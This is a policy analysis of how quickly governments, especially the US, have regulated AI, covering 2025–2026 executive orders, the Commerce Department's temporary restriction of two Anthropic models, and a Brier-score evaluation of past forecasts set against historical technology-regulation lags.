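In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed the legislation.

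### The president

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although most of the order concerned the government itself, according to AGORA's database entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked it in January 2025. If executive orders count as regulation, the United States regulated AI eleven months after ChatGPT's release, before the EU did, and deregulated it fifteen months later.

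Trump's own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), came on 2 June 2026 and directed agencies to create secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define frontier models by computing power (Mintz, 2026), so a model could fall under one definition but not the other.

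The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) judged that the order built "significant institutional architecture", and called it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

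In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed officials had issued the directive because they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The government has published neither the directive nor its reasons.

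The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often used this power to restrict sales of chips to China, but never so broadly.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic made commitments that included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of restoring the controls.

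OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

Several analysts call this licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it, because the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the limits on OpenAI to show that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

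The analysts and the order can both be right. The order's denial means only that the order creates no power to license models. It doesn't limit the Commerce Department's existing powers under the 2018 Act, which the department probably used against Anthropic.

The hardest coding question here is whether the United States now has a standing regulator for AI. The Commerce Department is permanent and has shown that it can take a model off the market. Its limited powers don't rule it out, because the Federal Power Commission counted as a regulator for electricity when it could license only dams. If the Commerce Department counts, the lag is 42 months.

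Against this, the 2018 Act controls exports, and nobody has tested in court whether it also covers a model's release at home. The program for reviewing models before release is voluntary, and the next president could end it by signing an order. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear. "None yet" seems the slightly better entry.

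### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The elections changed no AI law. Trump remains president until January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

But the Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote and which officials have to testify. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, and the unpublished framework is an obvious subject. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

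### The stages so far

The table counts from ChatGPT's release to the date of adoption. An asterisk marks a disputed coding.

| Jurisdiction | First dedicated law | Standing regulator | Full national regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7 months* | 7 months | 7 months* |
| European Union | 18 months | 18 months* | 18 months* |
| South Korea | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months* |
| United States (federal) | none after 48 months* | none after 48 months* | none after 48 months |

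The last column is the least reliable, because a strict coder could fairly decide that no government in the table has a full regime in December 2026. China's rules leave out tools that companies don't offer to the public, the EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and South Korea generally isn't fining anyone. The American entry for a first law leaves out the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Including it would change the entry to 30 months.

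The four jurisdictions are also an unrepresentative sample, since three of them were included because they passed comparatively strong rules. Japan's AI law of May 2025, by contrast, asks companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties, so it would be hard to say that it imposes duties.

### Counting from 2012

Counting from 2012 instead of ChatGPT's release adds about ten years to every lag. The first dedicated law then took twelve years in the EU and South Korea, and nine in China, where the 2021 recommendation rules count as the first AI law if the count starts in 2012. The United States has gone fourteen years without one. The three completed lags are close to the eleven-year median for a first law in the historical cases, whereas the lags from ChatGPT's release are a small fraction of it.

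The 2012 date has the same weakness as the 1969 date for the internet. AlexNet was a research result that nobody could buy, and its importance became clear only later. Starting from ChatGPT follows the usual convention, but it makes governments look quicker than they were. China's recommendation rules came eleven months before ChatGPT. The EU began work on its Act before proposing it in April 2021, and adopted it a little over three years after the proposal.

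## Forecasts of AI regulation since 2023 and where the comparisons misled

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Nine days later the New York Times published a forecast that the United States would take much longer. Since then expert panels, forecasting sites and betting markets have made numerical forecasts on similar questions, and some can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Forecasts that Congress would not act have mostly been right. Forecasts about regulation more broadly are harder to grade, partly because forecasters disagreed about what would count as regulation.

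### The New York Times forecast

In *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?*, Philbrick (2023) argued that "comprehensive federal regulation of advanced A.I. systems probably won't happen soon", because Congress and federal agencies had often taken decades to write rules for new technologies. Philbrick's main example was the railways, with more than half a century between the first public steam train and the law on railroad prices. Philbrick added that lawmakers were still struggling to protect digital privacy.

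The political scientist Jonathan Lewallen told the paper that Congress usually reacts to events, and that the exceptions tend to be technologies the government built itself, such as nuclear power. Philbrick acknowledged that policymakers might "defy history" this time, since members of Congress were holding hearings and seven AI companies had just agreed to voluntary safeguards.

A chart gave the waiting time for each technology. VideoAge International, a television trade magazine, repeated four of its figures: four years for nuclear energy, five for television, 20 for radio and 60 for railroads.

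Philbrick gave no probability or deadline, so scoring the forecast requires adding both. One reasonable reading is a 20% chance of a comprehensive federal AI law by the end of 2026.

### Expert panels

A few months earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had run a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. About twenty people took part, some experienced forecasters and others specialists in AI or policy. On average, only five or six of them forecast each question, and Metaculus reported the medians.

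They concluded that "meaningful" US action on AI before 2027 was unlikely. They counted a policy as meaningful only if it reduced existential risk by more than a trivial amount, so most of the laws that states and foreign governments have passed since then might not have qualified anyway. The participants gave a 15% chance to limits on computing power by 2027, 15% to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% to compulsory firmware that tracks how people use AI chips by 2028.

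On the plainest reading, the reporting forecast went wrong within months, because in October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training the most powerful models. Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2* reproduces the relevant passage of the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The question may instead have been about a rule still in force in 2026, or about a statute, but the published summary of the workshop doesn't make clear which was meant.

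The participants also put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one. "Moderate" meant bad enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of a major power. The 30% is not far from the record for steamboats, where two of five famous accidents led to a law within a year. Metaculus later recorded that the US had not restricted computing power before 2026.

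A second panel, of 24 American experts, was just as pessimistic. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, they judged eleven types of measure over three rounds in early 2025. They grew more sceptical with each round, and RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic risks was unlikely in the near term. This forecast also included no probability that could be scored.

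### Scoring the RAND question

The clearest test comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed programme that pooled estimates from several thousand analysts and members of the public. It asked whether the United States would enact a law before 1 January 2026 regulating AI systems or their development. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders and new agency rules under existing laws did not count. Neither did the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because in RAND's view it regulated the publication of AI-generated images and not AI systems. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

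Forecasters usually grade such estimates with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1.

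For the RAND question, the score is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. If Congress had passed a law, it would have been (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801. Some people add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", as Honner (2023) does with forecasts of rain in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*. That doubles every score for a yes-or-no question, so the crowd would get 0.0002. All the scores below use the first method.

The score of 0.0001 is flattering because it comes from the last forecast before the deadline. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd's forecast was about 4% on 1 May 2025, for a score of 0.0016, and had fallen to 1% by mid-July. Both scores are excellent, but one question about an unlikely event isn't enough to distinguish a skilled forecaster from someone who says no to everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*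 says the Brier score is good because it rewards people for giving their honest probability, but that its numbers are hard to interpret.

Excluding nuclear power and British electricity, which had laws from the start, the nine remaining historical cases went a combined 245 years before their first dedicated laws, a rate of 3.7% a year. That rate implies a chance of about 2.4% over the eight months from 1 May 2025 to the RAND deadline, which scores 0.0006. A forecast based on the historical cases alone would have scored better than the RAND crowd in May and worse in July, but the differences are too small to mean anything.

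### Other forecasts that have come due

Metaculus users also forecast individual rules. Their forecast for *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) fell from 10% in one copy of the question to 0.1% in a later one, and neither government introduced such a licence before the 2026 deadline. Their forecast for *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was an 88.5% chance that a president would revoke or substantially amend Biden's order before November 2028. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

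Forecasters were also confident that the EU would regulate foundation models. The Metaculus crowd's forecast reached 99% on *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which resolved "yes" in July 2024.

Traders on Manifold mostly bet play money. Its question *When will a national law be in force in the US* had attracted only four traders, who gave a 34% chance that a national AI safety law would be in force before 2026.

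| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive US law by the end of 2026 (one reading of Philbrick) | 20% | None so far | 0.04 if none passes |
| US limits on computing power by 2027 (workshop) | 15% | None so far | 0.02 if none follow |
| US reporting of large training runs by 2026 (workshop) | 15% | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 | 0.72, or 0.02 if the order doesn't count |
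| US or California training licences before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| US safety law in force before 2026 (Manifold, four traders) | 34% | No | 0.12 |
| Biden's order revoked or amended (Metaculus) | 88.5% | Yes | 0.01 |
| EU rules on foundation models (Metaculus) | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| US law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the 99% and the 1% date from the end of each question, when the answer was nearly obvious, while the workshop was forecasting up to five years ahead. The worst score in the table depends on a definition, so the forecasters' view of politics may have been sound.

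### Bets that close in a few weeks

Most of the questions still open concern 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in the summer, with 820 forecasters. It counts only new safety requirements that the government imposes on private companies because of a model's general capabilities. Manifold's question of the same name uses the same rules and stood at 26% in May. Two real-money markets, on Kalshi and Polymarket, had similar prices, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and the tracking site Orrery. The highest figures came from two other Manifold markets, *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* and *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*.

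| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety statute or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | Summer 2026 | 21% | 0.04 |
| Same event (Manifold) | May 2026 | 26% | 0.07 |
| Law restricting AI products by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | March 2026 | 32% | 0.10 |
| AI safety bill signed in 2026 (Polymarket) | May 2026 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Binding rules for the most capable models in 2026 (Manifold) | June 2026 | 35% | 0.12 |
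| Law overriding state AI laws by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 38% | 0.14 |

None of these had happened by early December. If none does, a forecast based on the historical rate of 3.7% a year will have scored better than every market in the table, at about 0.001.

That would be a lucky win, though, because federal rules came closer to being adopted than the outcome suggests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a stricter order, which he said could have hurt American competitiveness, more than a week before signing the voluntary one in June. If he had signed the stricter order and it had qualified, a forecaster at 3.7% would have scored 0.93.

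Manifold traders have also sometimes been too pessimistic about the chances of regulation. There are two undated copies of Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. What seems to be the earlier one gives 26% to limits on large models, 66% to rules for different categories of risk, and 66% to restrictions on pornographic deepfakes, all before January 2027. In the other copy the figures are 13%, 29% and 43%. Traders had lowered all three, including the deepfake restrictions, the only one that Congress apparently went on to pass, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

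The longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of federally mandated safety checks on AI models before January 2029 at 35% in August 2025, according to *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and at 25% about two months later. They thought a narrower rule more likely, giving an 83% chance in 2024 to a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models, in will_aldred and Lawrence's question *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*.

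### Who was actually using history

Of the forecasts above, only Philbrick's is explicitly based on earlier technologies. The workshop's remarks about disasters come next closest, but they express a general belief about politics and cite no cases.

It is mostly impossible to tell whether crowd forecasts relied on comparisons with earlier technologies. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked everyone for a short explanation with each forecast, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), but the crowd figure is an average, at first a simple one, and doesn't show why anyone chose a number. It has kept its 298 scored questions online but removed the comments. Joseph Matveyenko, one of its most accurate forecasters, begins with historical data to find a base rate, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, but that data could as easily be the share of bills that Congress passes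 as the history of railways.

One Manifold trader, apparently a bot, did explain a bet on the 2026 question, but without mentioning any earlier technology. The trader raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after an AI model searched the news and found that the White House was considering a vetting system for new models.

So the RAND crowd's good scores provide almost no evidence about whether comparisons with railways or electricity work. The errors below come mainly from Philbrick's article and from people who repeated its argument or made a similar one.

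### Counting only Congress

Philbrick's headline was about when the United States would regulate AI, but the answer covered comprehensive federal rules. Biden issued his executive order on AI two months later. California passed its law on frontier models in 2025, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Forecasting questions often leave out government action against a single company too, as the Anthropic case shows. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls aimed at frontier AI, but only if they applied broadly rather than to one company. The Manifold market on the most capable models, which opened four days after the Commerce Department acted, requires a federal law or a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department's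 unpublished letter to Anthropic meets neither question's conditions, although it did more to stop the release of a frontier model than any American statute has.

In Philbrick's defence, the forecast was explicitly about federal rules. The article also noted that existing agencies had some power over AI. The summary in *What's Congress Going to Do about AI?* (2023) gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission using competition law to stop large AI companies from dominating smaller ones.

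Forecasters interested in lasting rules can sensibly leave out executive actions. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after eighteen days. Forecasters who do count executive actions have to judge what an order can accomplish, which is easy to get wrong. The State of AI report predicted that Trump would ban state AI legislation by executive order and that the Supreme Court would strike down the ban. Trump's December 2025 order instead set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

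The mistake lies mostly with readers who take "no federal law" to mean "no regulation". By 2026, an American company with customers in Europe and an office in California was subject to a good deal of regulation.

### Start dates that don't match

The Times chart shows a lag of 60 years for railways, and the starting point in the text is "the first public, steam-powered train". That could be an English train of 1825 or an American one of 1830, because lags of 62 and 57 years both round to 60. If it was the English train, the count starts in England and ends in the United States.

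The end date is a bigger problem. Philbrick describes the law as giving the government power to set price rules, but the commission the law created could not set maximum rates until 1906. Measuring to 1906 would make the lag 76 or 81 years.

The same article gives two lags for nuclear energy. The lag is one year in the text, from the first atomic bombs in 1945 to the law of 1946, and four years in the chart, which would fit a start in 1942, when physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. If the count starts from the first regular public service, as it does in this report, the law came eleven years before the technology. The article's 20-year lag for radio would begin around 1907 if it ends with the Radio Act of 1927, but regular broadcasting only started in 1920, which makes the lag seven years.

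These choices matter when someone applies the chart to AI. If the count for nuclear energy starts with a laboratory result, the count for AI should too, which gives fourteen years from AlexNet to December 2026, or seventy from the Dartmouth workshop. Counting from the release of ChatGPT gives four years, but setting those beside nuclear energy's four years compares a product with an experiment.

The best defence is that Congress was slow to regulate railways whether it took 57, 62 or 81 years. Conclusions based on the short lags are less robust, because lags of one year, four years and minus eleven years lead to quite different conclusions about how soon a government can act.

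### Choosing the slow cases

The article opens with its forecast and then supports it with electricity, cars and railroads. The chart is less gloomy, since the median of the four figures that VideoAge repeated is 12.5 years, and two of the four are five years or less. Philbrick attributed the quick regulation of nuclear energy to the government's role in building it, but that doesn't explain television, which private companies developed.

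Congress regulated steamboats 49 years before railroads, although the same passage calls railroads the first American industry subject to federal regulation. Including steamboats, with their lag of 31 years, would have added a case between the extremes.

Setting nuclear energy aside was still reasonable, because companies built frontier AI and nobody had used it as a weapon of war before Congress took an interest. The slow cases hardly distort Philbrick's forecast, which was about comprehensive rules. Across all eleven histories collected here, the median wait is 53 years for a full national regime but 11 years for a first dedicated law, so someone who took the railways as typical of first laws would be badly wrong.

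People can also expect regulation too soon. The four Manifold traders gave a 34% chance of a safety law before 2026 and a 49% chance of one before 2027. Considering almost any of the histories would have lowered both estimates.

### Assuming that lawmakers don't learn

Philbrick used the missing privacy law as evidence that Congress is slow, but many people in Washington had drawn a different lesson from it. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, written six weeks after the Times article, MacCarthy (2023) traced many of the online world's troubles to "a failure to regulate early on" and welcomed the new interest in AI for that reason.

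That regret also shows in the AI bills. According to the trader's note on Manifold, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in May 2026. The bill would require safety disclosures from chatbots and checks on users' ages, similar to the rules lawmakers have been trying to impose on social media. A September draft went much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, the same idea that has divided the two chambers over children's online safety.

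Older evidence also suggests that governments learn from earlier technologies. British ministers had the railways in mind when they regulated electricity, and technologies that started after 1900 got their first laws sooner than earlier technologies did. A forecaster who averages the delay over two centuries ignores that trend.

The defence is that Congress has so far produced only bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Lawmakers can also draw opposite lessons from the same history. The September draft would override state AI laws, which appeals to people who think light and uniform rules built the American internet industry.

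Comparisons may also change what lawmakers regulate first. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which policymakers force AI into familiar categories. It argues that treating AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or steam, led the EU to sort AI systems by their use and pay less attention to what the underlying models could do. If this is right, legislatures that accept the electricity comparison will regulate applications before frontier models. That fits the European Commission's first proposal in 2021, which included little about models with many uses.

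They concede that reasoning by analogy is normal and often succeeds. They also want governments to treat the most advanced AI as an actor in society, alongside people, companies and the state, which would put it outside any reference class of earlier technologies. But that argument is about how to design institutions and can't be used to predict when regulation will happen.

### Treating the wait as a reason to wait

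VideoAge International turned a forecast into advice. The magazine agreed that AI clearly needs regulation. It then cited the chart, reported a general opinion that many AI rules would be obsolete before they took effect, and ended by hoping that the industry would meanwhile at least be clear about AI-generated content. The chart's evidence that Congress has been slow doesn't justify settling for labels. Earlier rules might have helped railway passengers and radio listeners, but a chart of waiting times can't show whether they would have.

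Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* argued that the press encouraged this habit. It collected reports from 2023 that described politicians as constantly trying to "catch up" with AI, and complained that such coverage presents delay as inevitable. The Times had mentioned the EU's bill that March, but Truthdig thought it should have asked why Europe was acting and Washington was not.

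Philbrick did not make this mistake. The article made no recommendations, and it quoted Microsoft's president and senators from both parties who wanted quick action. The most cautious person quoted was Representative Jay Obernolte, who said that lawmakers have to understand why they are regulating before they start. VideoAge repeated this almost word for word without naming him. Obernolte was not making an excuse for doing nothing, since he later co-wrote the national framework that was published in draft in June 2026. However, nearly three years is a long time to study the issue, and the framework is still a draft.

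### Where the comparison held

Philbrick was right about Congress, which has passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI in the more than three years since the article. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law on Steptoe's February 2026 list of selected AI bills.

The histories also correctly predicted some of the order of events. American states acted on AI before Congress did, as they had on railroads and electricity. Congress began with a narrow law about intimate images, much as the first lasting duties it placed on internet companies concerned children's data. AI companies made voluntary promises early, as insurers had written early rules for electrical wiring, and the federal programme for testing frontier models was still voluntary in late 2026.

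Outside the United States, the comparison predicted the timing of AI laws poorly if the count begins with ChatGPT. The median wait for a first law in the historical cases is 11 years, but China, the EU and South Korea took between seven months and just over two years. Counting from 2012, the wait was about twelve years for the EU and South Korea, and nine for China, whose 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms then count as its first AI law. Those waits are close to the historical median, but few people in 2023 would have chosen 2012 as the start date.

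Even the success with Congress is weaker evidence than it looks, because most bills fail, whatever they are about. Someone who had bet against every AI bill on Steptoe's list, without comparing AI to railways or any other technology, would have lost only once by February 2026.
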